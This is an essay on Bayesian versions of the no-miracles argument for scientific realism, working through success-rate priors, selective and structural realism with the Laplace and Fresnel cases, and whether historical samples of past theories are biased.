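Howson's objection means realists need a prior that an antirealist would accept. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann think they can get one from the record of how often theories succeed. They agree with Howson that the no-miracles argument fails if it starts from a single successful theory. But Putnam and Boyd started from the success of science in general, and the rate of success in a field can be evidence of how common true theories are there. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström 2025) sets out this argument and defends it against later criticism.

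Dawid and Hartmann compare the problem to a lottery with a million numbers. If the organisers sold all the tickets, somebody was bound to win, so the winner's one-in-a-million chance is no reason to suspect fraud. If they sold only ten, the chance of an honest win was 1 in 100,000, and someone who had thought it 1% likely that an employee leaked the winning number should now be about 99.9% sure of it. Similarly, we cannot tell whether a theory's success is surprising until we know roughly how many theories scientists tried.

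### From a success rate to a prior

To apply this to a field of research, we count all the theories that scientists have tested in it, including the ones that failed. Let R be the share that succeeded. If a new theory comes up in the field and we know nothing else about it, Dawid and Hartmann take R as the probability P(S) that it will succeed. Adding the true and false cases, as in Bayes's theorem, gives the law of total probability:

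P(S) = P(T) × P(S | T) + [1 − P(T)] × k

where k is the false-positive rate. Neither P(S | T) nor 1 − P(T) can be more than 1. Replacing both with 1 therefore cannot make the right-hand side smaller:

P(S) ≤ P(T) + k, and so P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

If theories in the field succeed more often than false theories do, some of them must be true. An antirealist who accepts the values of R and k can no longer choose a prior as low as she likes.

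We can also solve the equation exactly, which gives P(T) = [P(S) − k] / [P(S | T) − k]. Suppose that scientists have tested 100 theories, that 60 succeeded, and that true theories always succeed. If 10% of false theories succeed, about 56 of the 100 must be true. All 56 succeed, and so do about 4 of the 44 false ones. A new theory has a prior of about 0.56, and success raises its probability to about 0.93. But if half of false theories succeed, only 20 of the 100 are true, and they succeed along with 40 of the 80 false ones. The prior is then 0.2, and success raises it to 0.33.

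| Share of false theories that succeed (k) | Prior probability of truth | Probability of truth after success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

Magnus and Callender had used the same equation to show that a realist who assumes a high P(S) unknowingly assumes a high base rate. Dawid and Hartmann estimate P(S) from the record instead of assuming it.

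The success rate does not have to be high. As Dyck notes, a successful theory must be more likely true than false if R is more than twice k. For example, if 3% of all theories succeed but only 1% of false ones do, the prior is about 2% and success raises it to 67%. The assumption that true theories always succeed is the least favourable one for the realist. If 60 of 100 theories succeeded, with k at 10% and true theories succeeding only 80% of the time, about 71 of the 100 would have to be true.

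### The argument returns to k

The record of successes and failures gives only R, but the equation has two unknowns, P(T) and k. Two people who agree that 60 of 100 theories succeeded can still disagree about whether 56 of them were true or only 20. Testing new theories will not settle this, because a test shows whether a theory succeeds, not whether it is true.

The pessimist can therefore use the same cases to argue that k is high. Every successful theory that scientists now regard as badly wrong is a false positive, and enough of them would raise k towards R. Laudan guessed that about six in seven successful theories were false. In a field where 60 of 100 theories succeeded, that would mean about 51 false successes and 9 true ones. If those 9 were the only true theories, 51 of the 91 false theories would have succeeded, so k would be 56% and success would be very weak evidence of truth.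 But in a field where only 30 of 1,000 theories succeeded, the same ratio and assumption would give about 26 false successes among 996 false theories, so k would be only 2.6%.

Realists sometimes defend a very low k with figures like the one-in-a-billion chance of matching the electron's magnetism by luck. Physicists have not tried anything like a billion theories, so luck is a poor explanation even after we allow for selection. However, k covers every way a theory can succeed without being approximately true. If, as Vickers thinks, Sommerfeld's theory shared mathematical structure with Dirac's, the chance that its formula for the hydrogen lines would be right was not one in a billion.

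The value of k also depends on which theories we count. An antirealist may agree that an arbitrary false theory would almost certainly fail. But Dyck points out that scientists discard clearly inferior theories before testing, and that a false theory that remains will probably succeed more often than an arbitrary one would.

Suppose scientists in a field have tested 100 serious theories. All 20 of the true theories succeed, and so do 16 of the 80 false ones. Then R is 36%, k is 20%, and 20 of the 36 successful theories, or 56%, are true. Now add 900 hopeless theories that are all false and all fail. R falls to 3.6% and k to 1.6%, but 20 of the 36 successful theories are still true. The realist can use either population, provided both rates come from the same one. If she took R from the serious theories and k from the larger group, she would conclude that a successful theory was 97% likely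 to be true, when the correct figure is 56%.

Nobody has made such a count for a real field. It would require deciding what counts as one theory, what counts as a success and where the field ends. Magnus and Callender think a fair count is impossible. Nyström replies that a realist does not need exact figures. If k were known to be below 5%, any success rate above 10% would make a successful theory more likely true than false. Dyck worries that even rough figures would be biased, because the gaps in the historical record are not random. If historians have forgotten many failed theories, for example, R will look higher than it was.

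### Biased selection and stable theories

Like Worrall, Leah Henderson objects in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* (2017) that scientists do not pick theories at random. Henderson then uses the no-miracles argument about science as a whole to support the one about a single theory. As Nyström explains it, the high success rate of science is evidence that scientists' way of choosing theories favours approximately true ones, so a theory they choose has a higher prior probability of being approximately true than one picked at random.

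Dyck and the philosopher Florian Boge both object that a bias towards truth does not set a lower limit on the prior. Suppose that scientists are 50 times as likely to choose a true theory as a false one. If 1 possible theory in 100 is true, about a third of the theories they choose will be true, and a success with the realist's likelihood ratio of 19 will raise the probability that a chosen theory is true to about 91%. But if 1 possible theory in a million is true, about 1 in 20,000 of the chosen theories will be true, and the same success will raise the probability to only about 0.1%. Henderson is right that scientists do not choose theories at random, but we also need to know how rare true theories are among the possible ones. Dawid and Hartmann's bound avoids this difficulty because it applies directly to the theories that scientists chose to test.

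Sprenger uses a different kind of evidence, how long a successful theory has lasted without a major change. He was responding to Ludwig Fahrbach's claim that the main theories of science have been stable for decades. Sprenger argues that stability is evidence that a theory has few satisfactory alternatives, meaning theories that fit the present data and theoretical requirements but predict different results in future experiments. If there were many, scientists would probably have found one by now.

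His model starts with the probability that a theory has no alternatives. If this is 10%, his assumptions imply an average of nine alternatives, including those nobody has thought of. He assumes that a theory with *j* alternatives has a probability of 1/(*j* + 1) of being empirically adequate, since nothing favours it over the others. For convenience, he also assumes that the theory, if successful, has the same probability of surviving 30 to 50 years without a major change. A theory with one alternative, for example, has a 50% chance of being adequate and, if successful, a 50% chance of surviving.

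On these assumptions, the theory is about 26% likely to be adequate before we have any evidence. If a quarter of inadequate theories succeed, success alone raises that probability to 58%, and success followed by decades of stability raises it to 84%. If inadequate theories always succeed, success is no evidence, but stability still raises the probability from 26% to 56%.

Stability is good evidence for a theory only where scientists would have replaced the theory if they had found a better one. When Sprenger changed the model so that scientists were very reluctant to give up an established theory, stability added little support. A field can also look more stable than it is. He mentions evolutionary biology, where the basic principles have stayed the same while biologists have argued fiercely about what "fitness" and "natural selection" mean. He concludes that the no-miracles argument may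 be strong in one discipline and weak in another, depending on their histories.

Sprenger says that his assumptions are as plausible for an antirealist as for a realist, but an antirealist could reasonably reject the assumption that a theory with no alternatives is certain to be empirically adequate. It rules out the possibility that every theory meeting the present requirements is wrong, as every theory of planetary motion that required perfect circles was. The model is also about empirical adequacy, and it counts theories as one if they predict the same observations, so van Fraassen could accept the whole argument without believing in electrons.

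### Does past success bear on a new theory?

Dawid and Hartmann's estimate assumes that a new theory is as likely to succeed as earlier theories in its field were. Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that this assumption is justified. He imagines a fairly successful group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece. A new forecaster arrives, and we know only that she also makes claims about the weather. Boge thinks we would want to know whether she shares the others' methods or beliefs before expecting her to do as well as they did.

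The problem is worse for novel predictions, because a new theory makes them where it disagrees with the old ones. Newton's mechanics and special relativity had both succeeded, but general relativity could easily have been wrong where it departed from Newton. Physicists had also considered many alternatives to general relativity, and Boge asks whether the earlier successes should have led them to expect all of those alternatives to succeed too.

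Nyström answers by working out how we should learn about a success rate. We start with several hypotheses about what share of all the field's theories, past, present and future, are successful. The probability that a new theory will succeed is the average of these shares, weighted by how probable we think each hypothesis is. Whenever a theory succeeds, hypotheses with shares above this average become more probable and those with shares below it become less probable.

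For example, someone who gives equal probability to success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% gives the next theory a 0.5 probability of succeeding. If that theory succeeds, the three rates have probabilities of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the probability that the following theory succeeds rises to 0.62. If it fails, that probability falls to 0.38. A past success therefore makes the next theory's success more probable, even though the next theory's success would not logically imply that the earlier one succeeded. Nyström shows that updating does not need such an implication, contrary to Boge's suggestion.

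The same procedure brings people with different starting opinions closer together. A sceptic who is 90% sure that the success rate is 20%, and divides the rest equally between 50% and 80%, starts with an expectation of about 0.25. If six of the next ten theories succeed, the sceptic's expectation rises to 0.49 and the first person's to 0.58. Dawid and Hartmann think this is what protects their argument from the base-rate fallacy. A single theory makes a limited number of predictions, but a field keeps producing new theories to test, so an antirealist who thinks there is too little data can wait for more. However, more data brings together only people's estimates of the success rate, and those who disagree about k can still draw different conclusions about truth.

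Nyström accepts that we sometimes know something about a new theory that makes the general rate a poor guide. We may know, for instance, that earlier forecasters used a good method and the new one does not. But he thinks the critic has to say what the relevant difference is, since it could as easily favour the new theory. He also sees nothing wrong with having expected alternatives to general relativity to succeed, though they later failed, just as a forecast of an 80% chance of rain can be reasonable even if the day turns out dry.

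This answer works well when theories come one at a time, but rival theories are harder to handle. If five theories predict different amounts for the bending of starlight, at most one of them can be right. Their average chance of success is therefore at most 20%, so we cannot give each of them a 60% chance. Learning that a theory has several untested rivals thus gives us specific information that should lower our expectation of its success. A fair count would include the rivals that failed, which may make R in a competitive field much lower than a list of the field's famous theories suggests.

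### Theories that cannot all be true

Boge also argues that in some fields the prior P(T) has an upper limit, which can be below Dawid and Hartmann's lower limit. He sorts the theories in a field into classes, so that theories can all be approximately true together if and only if they are in the same class. Newton's theory of gravity can share a class with Einstein's, because Newton's is a limiting case of Einstein's. If there are c classes, at most one of them contains approximately true theories, and Boge infers that P(T) can be at most 1/c.

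Suppose that there are four classes and that 60% of the field's theories succeed. P(T) is then at most 0.25. If true theories always succeed, the law of total probability gives

0.6 ≤ 0.25 + 0.75 × k, so k ≥ 0.35/0.75 ≈ 0.47

Even if 25 of 100 theories are true and all 25 succeed, the other 35 of the 60 successes must come from the 75 false theories. A successful theory is then at most 42% likely to be true. A realist who claims that k is only 0.1 would need a prior of about 0.56, more than twice Boge's limit. With two classes, k must be at least 0.2, and with ten, at least 0.56.

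Boge relies on theories that coexist today, rather than on discarded ones as Laudan does. His main example is nuclear physics, where physicists use successful models that contradict one another.

Nyström agrees with the algebra but questions whether many fields have a large number of incompatible classes. His main reply is that the conflict does not show anything wrong with estimating P(S) from past success. Someone who finds that many incompatible theories succeed can go on expecting success and conclude that false theories often succeed, which means giving up the realist's assumption that k is low. Nyström points out that many pessimists already hold this view.

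The limit of 1/c is also less certain than the algebra. It follows if the theories are spread evenly over the classes, or if we have no reason to think one class more likely than another to contain the truth. But 70 of 100 theories might belong to one class and 10 to each of the other three. If the large class were the true one, 70% of the theories could be approximately true. Physicists may also have evidence that favours one class. Boge's limit is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that there are four classes, but someone who knows more may be entitled to a higher prior.

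Nyström's defence makes a good case that the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. If P(S | T) is high, k is low and theories in the field succeed often enough, a successful theory is probably true, whatever prior an antirealist would prefer to start with. Nyström, Dawid and Hartmann all leave open whether the premises are true. A careful historical count could in principle supply the success rate, but not k. In a field with four incompatible classes, a realist would also have to explain why so many theories that cannot all be true have succeeded.

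### When nobody can find an alternative

Some theories have no record of success because nobody can test them yet. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its characteristic predictions at energies far beyond the reach of any present experiment. Many physicists have still trusted it, partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) ask whether such a failed search can be second-order evidence for a theory.

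Dellsén's formula showed how a failed search can make it more probable that a theory has no serious rival. Dawid and colleagues add that the fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that the theory scientists already have is the right one. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search raises the theory's probability for anyone who is not already certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

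They use "the right one" to mean the empirically adequate theory. They explain that the argument might fail if it were about truth, because anyone can construct infinitely many theories that make the same predictions, for instance by adding a quantity that has no effect on anything. They therefore count theories with the same predictions as one, as Sprenger does in his model of stability.

The proof shows that the probability rises, but not by how much. Scientists may have failed to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose we think a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. It has an 80% chance of being adequate in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, so its probability of being adequate starts at 45%. If the problem is easy, scientists would have a 90% chance of finding one of the many alternatives, and their failure raises the theory's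 probability to 74%. If the problem is hard, they would have only a 10% chance, and their failure raises it to just 47%. If we think the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, the theory's probability rises to 57%, but our confidence that the problem is hard also rises, from 50% to 63%.

The search for the Higgs particle is an encouraging example. From the 1980s, physicists strongly believed that only some form of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, could account for their data. They were confident that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would find evidence of it, and in 2012 those experiments found a Higgs particle. Dawid and colleagues note that the physicists had trusted the general principle and not any specific model, since the mechanism could have involved one new field or several. A no-alternatives argument is easier to defend for a broad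 principle than for a detailed theory, because the principle includes many possibilities that would otherwise count as alternatives.

The success of one such argument is not enough to show how much to trust the next. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at how similar theories have done. Repeated correct predictions by theories in a research programme suggest that those theories had few alternatives, because scientists choosing among many would often have picked the wrong one. We could then use what we have learned about the number of alternatives as a prior for a similar new theory. They present this as an informal sketch that gives at best a partial justification.

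It also depends on the step that Boge questioned with his weather forecasters. A string theorist who argues this way has to assume that the successes of particle physics at energies we can reach are a guide to energies many orders of magnitude higher. The shared mathematics and methods may be a reason to expect some of that success to carry over, but no experiment has yet tested whether a theory chosen this way succeeds at those energies.

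## The selective realist view: believe only the parts that did the work

So far we have treated a theory as a single claim that is either approximately true or not. But Fresnel's theory of light contained equations that physicists still use and posited an ether they have abandoned. Selective realists think that a theory's success is evidence only for the parts that produced it. If those parts have usually survived, a long list of discarded theories need not worry a realist.

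Philip Kitcher and Psillos developed this view independently in the early 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, which its explanations use, from things that only have to exist for the explanations to be true. Psillos called his version *divide et impera* ("divide and rule") and separated the claims that a successful prediction needed from those it didn't need. Both argued that later theories had kept the parts that made earlier ones successful.

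In terms of probability, T now means "the parts of the theory responsible for its success are approximately true". The realist believes less than before, but the false-positive rate k falls, because a discarded theory counts as a false positive only if those parts were false too.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

Sound travels through air as a series of compressions. Newton calculated its speed as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density. At 0°C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Newton had in effect assumed that the air stays at the same temperature while the sound compresses it. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that compression warms air, which makes it push back harder, and that in a sound wave the heat has no time to escape.

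Laplace believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. We can set out his later derivation, from 1823, with four assumptions about heat:

1. Heat is a fluid, and compression squeezes some of it out of hiding, which warms the air.
2. A given mass of air contains a definite total amount of heat, which depends only on its pressure and density.
3. No heat enters or leaves the air while a sound wave compresses it.
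4. Air needs more heat to warm it by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume, and the ratio of the two amounts is a fixed number, γ.

In mechanics, the square of the speed of sound equals dP/dρ, the rate at which pressure rises with density. By the second assumption, a small change in pressure and density changes the heat in the air by A dP + B dρ, where A and B depend on the state of the air. By the third, this change is zero, so dP/dρ = −B/A. The fourth assumption and the ordinary gas law together imply that −B/A = γP/ρ. The speed is then √(γP/ρ), which is 331 metres per second with the modern value of γ, 1.4.

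Laplace was trying to explain a speed that physicists had already measured, so a strict realist might give him less credit than Fresnel. But experimenters could measure γ without using sound, and nobody had to adjust its value to match the measured speed.

The calculation doesn't use the first assumption and would be the same if heat were a kind of motion. The third and fourth are still part of modern physics. The second is harder for the selective realist, because Laplace used it and it is false. A gas has no definite total amount of heat, since compressing it can turn work into heat. However, the calculation needs only the expression A dP + B dρ for the heat that enters during a small change, and modern thermodynamics keeps that expression. Alai, in *Second-level evidence for future-proof science?*, agrees with Psillos that Laplace used the caloric hypothesis but that the prediction "did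 not depend on this hypothesis".

### Fresnel and the ether

Fresnel's equations tell us how much light a surface such as glass reflects. The simplest case is light that vibrates parallel to the surface. Let the incoming wave have an amplitude (the size of its vibration) of 1, the reflected wave *r* and the transmitted wave *t*. The incoming light makes an angle *i* with a line at right angles to the surface, and the transmitted light makes an angle *j*. Fresnel needed two equations:

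1 + r = t

(1 − r²) cot i = t² cot j

In the first equation, the vibration just outside the glass matches the vibration just inside. In the second, the energy that arrives and is not reflected passes into the glass. Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

r = −sin(i − j) / sin(i + j)

Light travels about 1.5 times as fast in air as in glass. For light that arrives almost straight on, *r* is about −0.2, so the glass reflects about 4% of the energy.

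| Fresnel's assumption | What the derivation needed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Light is a vibration of the molecules of an elastic ether | Something that vibrates at right angles to the ray | Physicists gave up the ether, and the electric field took its place |
| A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude | The whole assumption | It survived |
| No energy disappears at the surface | The whole assumption | It survived |
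| Vibrations along the surface match on both sides | The whole assumption | It survived, for the electric field |
| The ether is denser in glass than in air but equally stiff | The factors cot i and cot j | The electrical properties of glass now explain them |

Fresnel stated the second assumption in terms of how far ether molecules move. But as Vickers notes, only the general relation between energy and amplitude helped produce the result. A selective realist can therefore say that Fresnel was right about the energy of light and wrong about what vibrates.

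### Believing only the structure

Psillos thinks the surviving parts in the table include real knowledge about light as well as equations. Worrall claimed less in 1989, when he revived Poincaré's view that we can know only the relations between things and called it structural realism. Pierre Duhem had defended a similar position in 1906. He thought physicists keep the part of a theory that classifies experimental laws and discard the part that explains them, and he took successful novel predictions as a sign that the classification matches real relations.

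The two sides disagree about which claims are structural. Psillos offered the conservation of energy and the relation between energy and amplitude as claims that go beyond structure. Ioannis Votsis replied that each is a mathematical relation between quantities that are observable in a broad sense, because we can measure them. Vickers objects that almost anything in physics would then be observable. He also complains that structural realists use "structure" in so many ways that it is hard to see what could be a counterexample to their view.

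The philosopher Frank Ramsey provided one way to make the idea exact. We take everything a theory asserts and replace each word for something unobservable with "something". "Electrons repel one another and leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "There are things of some kind that stand in some relation to one another and leave tracks in cloud chambers". The result, called the theory's Ramsey sentence, has the same observable consequences as the theory. Worrall later adopted this version of structural realism, which avoids the question of whether "ether" referred to anything because the word no longer appears.

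However, the mathematician Max Newman had shown in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell, that such a sentence has very little content. Suppose a theory implies that ten unobservable things stand in some relation that puts them in a line. Any ten things stand in such a relation, because we can list them in any order and let the relation be "comes earlier on the list". So we have learned only that there are at least ten things. In general, if a theory is empirically adequate and the world contains enough things, its Ramsey sentence must be true. Someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes hardly more than van Fraassen's agnostic.

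A structural realist can reply that only real relations count, such as forces, and not arbitrary lists. That is what Poincaré had in mind. But then we need to know which relations are real, and the bare structure does not contain that knowledge. The reply seems to me to work only as a reason to give up pure structural realism, since it brings the view close to Psillos's.

### The charge of hindsight

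Kyle Stanford objects that realists will inevitably find the working parts of a past theory to be true, because they use present science to judge both which parts worked and which were true. Physicists today believe in the conservation of energy and not in the ether. A realist looking back at Fresnel will therefore call energy conservation true and the ether false, and will also tend to credit his success to energy conservation. The judgements about truth and success would agree even if success had nothing to do with truth.

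Psillos replies that we can find out what produced a success without asking what came later. His example is Newton's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's law, applied to the pull of the other planets, accounts for 531 arc-seconds of this turning per century. Before Einstein had a theory to replace Newton's, he knew which part of Newton's theory had produced that figure. He required his own theory to yield Newton's law as a limiting case, and then used the curvature of spacetime to explain the small remainder.

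This is a good answer when the task is to check whether a prediction follows from certain assumptions. That is a matter of mathematics, and a reader in 1823 could have confirmed that Laplace's calculation uses no claim about what heat is made of. Hindsight helps more with finding a weaker assumption to replace a false one. Laplace had little reason to replace "air contains a definite amount of heat" with a claim about small changes, because physicists showed only later that the first claim was false.

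Stanford and Hasok Chang also object that an assumption can survive without being true, since a new theory may inherit an old mistake. Psillos answers that truth best explains why successive theories retain the same assumptions and keep succeeding with them. His answer is another inference to the best explanation, so it will not persuade anyone who rejected the no-miracles argument for relying on one.

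### Which assumptions were essential?

Psillos considered an assumption essential to a prediction if the other assumptions could not yield the prediction without it and no other available assumption could take its place. A replacement counted only if it was consistent with the rest of the theory and scientists had not invented it just to get the right answer.

In 2006 Timothy Lyons attacked the second condition. Whether a replacement is available does not affect whether the original assumption helped to produce the prediction. The condition is also too vague to apply, because Psillos did not say when the replacement has to be available. Lyons concluded that realists should give credit to every assumption that scientists actually used. Many of those assumptions were false, including Kepler's ideas about the force from the Sun, so selective realism fails on this reading.

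Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, answers with an everyday example. A doctor thinks you have an adenovirus, one of several viruses that cause colds, and correctly predicts how your symptoms will develop. In fact you have a different cold virus. The doctor's false belief entails a true one, that you have some cold virus, and nobody would call the prediction's success a miracle because that true belief was enough to make it.

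Vickers therefore proposes that an assumption does not deserve belief if it contributes to a successful prediction only because it entails a weaker claim that would have been enough for that prediction. He applies this to Bohr, who correctly predicted the lines in the spectrum of ionised helium. Bohr assumed that the electron is confined to certain orbits, which entails that it can have only certain energies, and the prediction follows from this weaker claim alone. Electrons do not move in such orbits, but the claim about energies is still approximately true.

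The criterion needs the word "solely" because any claim P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is. If entailment were enough, a realist could excuse any false assumption by choosing a Q that leaves the prediction unchanged. Vickers replies that P did not do its work by entailing something so contrived, though he does not try to define this exactly. He also mentions a problem that he leaves unsolved. Suppose a lift stops working if two passengers together weigh 150 kg or more, and we assume that each weighs at least 80 kg. We could weaken either assumption to 70 kg and still predict that the lift will stop, so by the criterion we should believe neither as it stands. But if we weaken both to 70 kg, we lose the prediction.

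Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, defends a similar criterion, that an assumption is essential if no part of it would have been enough for the prediction. Alai bases this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should assume no more than we need to explain a success. The criterion avoids Lyons's complaint about availability because the stronger claim already contains the weaker one.

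### How far to weaken a claim

Vickers says that Bohr's success did not confirm the orbits. This is true only in the sense that the success gave no reason to add orbits to the claim that electrons have only certain energies. It still made the orbits much more probable. Suppose a physicist thought it 20% likely that electrons have only certain energies and 15% likely that they also travel on orbits. Suppose too that the claim about energies implies the helium result, which otherwise had one chance in 20. After the success, the claim about energies is about 83% likely and the claim that adds orbits is 62.5% likely. The second is still exactly three-quarters as probable as the first, as it was before the success.

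By the same arithmetic, the probability that a theory is true stayed a fixed fraction of the probability that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen could therefore extend the realist's criterion and argue that if we should drop the orbits because the energies are enough, perhaps we should also drop the energies because the observable regularities are enough. Alai concedes that, as a matter of pure logic, only the prediction itself is essential to deriving it. Vickers allows that the weakening may end with abstract structure, while Alai denies that the criterion forces realists to accept only Ramsey sentences.

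A realist needs a reason to stop earlier. The best reason is probably that a single claim often helps to produce many predictions. Fixed energies explain the spectra of both hydrogen and ionised helium. If we replace that claim with two separate statements about spectra, we lose the reason for expecting both. Dean Peters has criticised Vickers's criterion for missing this unifying role, which is easy to overlook when we examine one prediction at a time. But Fresnel's contemporaries also liked the ether for its unifying role, so unification cannot be a perfect guide.

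### Working parts that were false

The most direct challenge to selective realism is a successful prediction that depended on false claims that cannot be weakened into something true. Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, finds such a prediction in the theory that miasmas, or bad air, cause disease. According to the version that dominated British medicine from the 1840s to the 1870s, rotting matter gives off organic material that spreads through the air and makes people ill.

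The theory implied that miasma should thin out with height, so that fewer people on high ground would die of cholera. William Farr, a government statistician, gave this relation an exact form in his report on the epidemic of 1848–49:

c = c′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here c is the death rate at height e above the Thames, c′ is the rate at a greater height e′, and a is a constant. If a were 10 feet, the death rate at 10 feet would be twice the rate at 30 feet. Farr found that the law agreed remarkably well with the London figures, and again when he tested it on smaller districts. Liverpool's medical officer reported that it held there too. The chemist Robert Angus Smith also found that the air contained the most organic matter in the Manchester districts with the highest death rates.

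Tulodziecki identifies three assumptions behind these predictions: that rotting matter gives off something that causes disease, that this material hangs in the air, and that the air carries it to people. The theory did not specify what the material was, so Tulodziecki thinks the assumptions were already as weak as they could be, yet germ theory kept none of them.

A realist can question how impressive the success was. The miasma theory may explain why deaths fall with height, but it does not obviously supply Farr's formula or the value of a. A realist can also try a weaker claim, that people on low ground were more exposed to something harmful from filth. This is true because cholera spreads through water contaminated by sewage, and people in many low-lying parts of London drank from the polluted Thames. The claim is also enough to predict that deaths fall with height. But it assumes the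 link between height and exposure, which the miasma theory had explained by the thinning of the air, so it saves the realist's position by leaving out most of what made the theory an explanation.

Gustav Kirchhoff's theory of how light spreads after passing through an opening is another hard case. Kirchhoff assumed that the light within the opening is the same as it would be without the screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the screen. Vickers reports that the theory's predictions are highly accurate, but he and Saatsi have argued that some of the parts used to derive them are not even approximately true.

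The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2021 Boge offered other counterexamples from science still in use, in nuclear physics and psychological testing. The shell model of the nucleus treats protons and neutrons as moving almost freely, and it correctly predicts which numbers of them make a nucleus unusually stable. The liquid-drop model treats them as interacting strongly, like molecules in a drop of water, and it correctly predicts how a nucleus vibrates as a whole. Each model needs its own assumption to get its results, so the conflicting assumptions are both working parts. In psychological testing, one family of theories allows some questions to separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others do, and a rival theory rules this out in any genuine measurement.

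The nuclear case is stronger than the testing case, whose predictions are less precise. It also avoids the problem of hindsight, because nobody needs a later theory to decide that an earlier one was false. A realist may still hope to show that each assumption is a good approximation under different conditions.

### Picking out the working parts in advance

Someone deciding what to believe today cannot wait for the next theory. Stanford thinks selective realism fails for this reason, since realists wanted to know which parts of current science to trust. Vickers replies that answering a historical counterexample is a separate task, which only requires the realist to show that the false assumption did not deserve belief, not to say which assumptions do. This is a fair defence against Laudan, but it does not tell us what to believe about electrons.

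Alai accepts that it is practically impossible to tell in advance whether an assumption is essential, partly because how much a scientist has to assume depends on what else they know. We find out only when later research shows that an assumption was false, and so was not essential. Alai regards this as natural and even an advantage. But if we count an assumption as inessential because it turned out to be false, no historical case could ever show that an essential assumption was false. Stanford's charge then applies fully. A realist who wants history to support selective realism has to show separately, as with Laplace's caloric, that the prediction did not need the false part.

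Vickers is more hopeful that scientists can identify the assumptions a derivation doesn't need. They can go through it one assumption at a time and ask whether something weaker would be enough. Bohr could have noticed that his prediction needed only the energies, and could even have guessed that a later theory would drop the orbits. Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier showed this kind of caution in 1783, when they described heat both as a fluid and as a motion of particles, and relied on principles they thought would hold either way.

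But scientists may be unable to give up an assumption even when they can see that a calculation does not need it. Vickers admits that physicists in Bohr's time may have been unable to conceive of an electron with a fixed energy but no fixed orbit. Maxwell's equations do not need an ether, yet Maxwell wrote in 1878 that a material substance undoubtedly fills the space between the stars. Fixed orbits and the ether both seemed to follow from the parts of the theories that worked. Vickers suggests that realists should be wary of such beliefs in fundamental physics, and has since looked to scientific consensus for a guide to what they should believe.

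We can apply this advice to quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the electron's magnetism extremely well. An undiscovered heavy particle would change that prediction only slightly, and the heavier the particle, the smaller the change. The agreement with experiment therefore gives little support to what the theory implies about distances far smaller than those the experiment can probe. Physicists can work this out without waiting for a successor theory. But they cannot work out in the same way whether one of the remaining assumptions seems indispensable only because nobody has thought of a way to do without it.

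## Whether past theories are a fair sample

Selective realists argue that the false parts of the theories the pessimist cites did not produce their success. Other realists ask whether the examples are typical. Laudan chose his twelve theories because they had succeeded and were false, and Park (2011), in *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction*, calls generalising from them a fallacy of biased statistics. The twelve cases show that some successful past theories were false, but the pessimist has to show that most were.

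### What a fair test would need

A fair test would require a defined population of theories, a random sample from it, a rule for counting theories, a measure of success and a way to tell which theories were true. Different choices can give very different results.

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, imagines 100 scientific fields, each accepting one theory at a time. If every field has replaced its theory three times, scientists have accepted 400 theories and rejected 300 of them, or 75%. But a historian might regard two of the three changes in each field as corrections to a single continuing theory. The same history would then contain only 200 theories, of which scientists have rejected half.

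The sample also depends on how we measure success, since counting only theories that made successful novel predictions excludes most of Laudan's cases. Truth is even harder to judge, because we assess most past theories by present ones, whose own truth is in dispute.

We also need to know what share of theories must be false to undermine realism. Fahrbach distinguishes a strong pessimist, who expects scientists to reject most current theories, from a weak one, who expects them to reject a significant fraction, such as 20%. He thinks that even the weak conclusion would refute realism, because nobody knows which theories will be rejected. That seems too strong, because most realists claim only that successful theories are probably true. If 20% of successful theories were false, one picked at random would still be 80% likely to be true.

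### Mizrahi's random samples

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked examples with random ones. He had first tried this in 2013, when he collected 124 instances of "theory" from reference works and picked 40 at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 72% of the 40 were accepted, 15% were abandoned and 12% were debated, which works out to 29, 6 and 5 theories.

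In 2016 he searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and again picked 40 at random. He classed ether, absolute space and epigenesis (the idea that an embryo forms its parts gradually) as abandoned.

| | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to draw from | 124 | 1,046 |
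| Accepted | 29 | 32 |
| Abandoned | 6 | 3 |
| Debated | 5 | 5 |
| Likely share of abandoned entries in the whole pool | 7% to 29% | 3% to 20% |

The last row gives the 95% margin of error. If 6 theories out of 40 are abandoned, the share in the whole pool could easily be as low as 7% or as high as 29%. Even if we count the five debated theories of 2013 as abandoned, the upper end is only 43%. So a sample of 40 is enough to make it very unlikely that most theories in Mizrahi's pool were abandoned. But the margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, and the pool itself may not represent the history of science.

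Ruhmkorff points out in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that three of the four works Mizrahi used in 2013 were not mainly about history. People who write dictionaries for chemistry students have little reason to include every theory that chemists once believed. Two of the three works Mizrahi used in 2016 were also dictionaries of present science.

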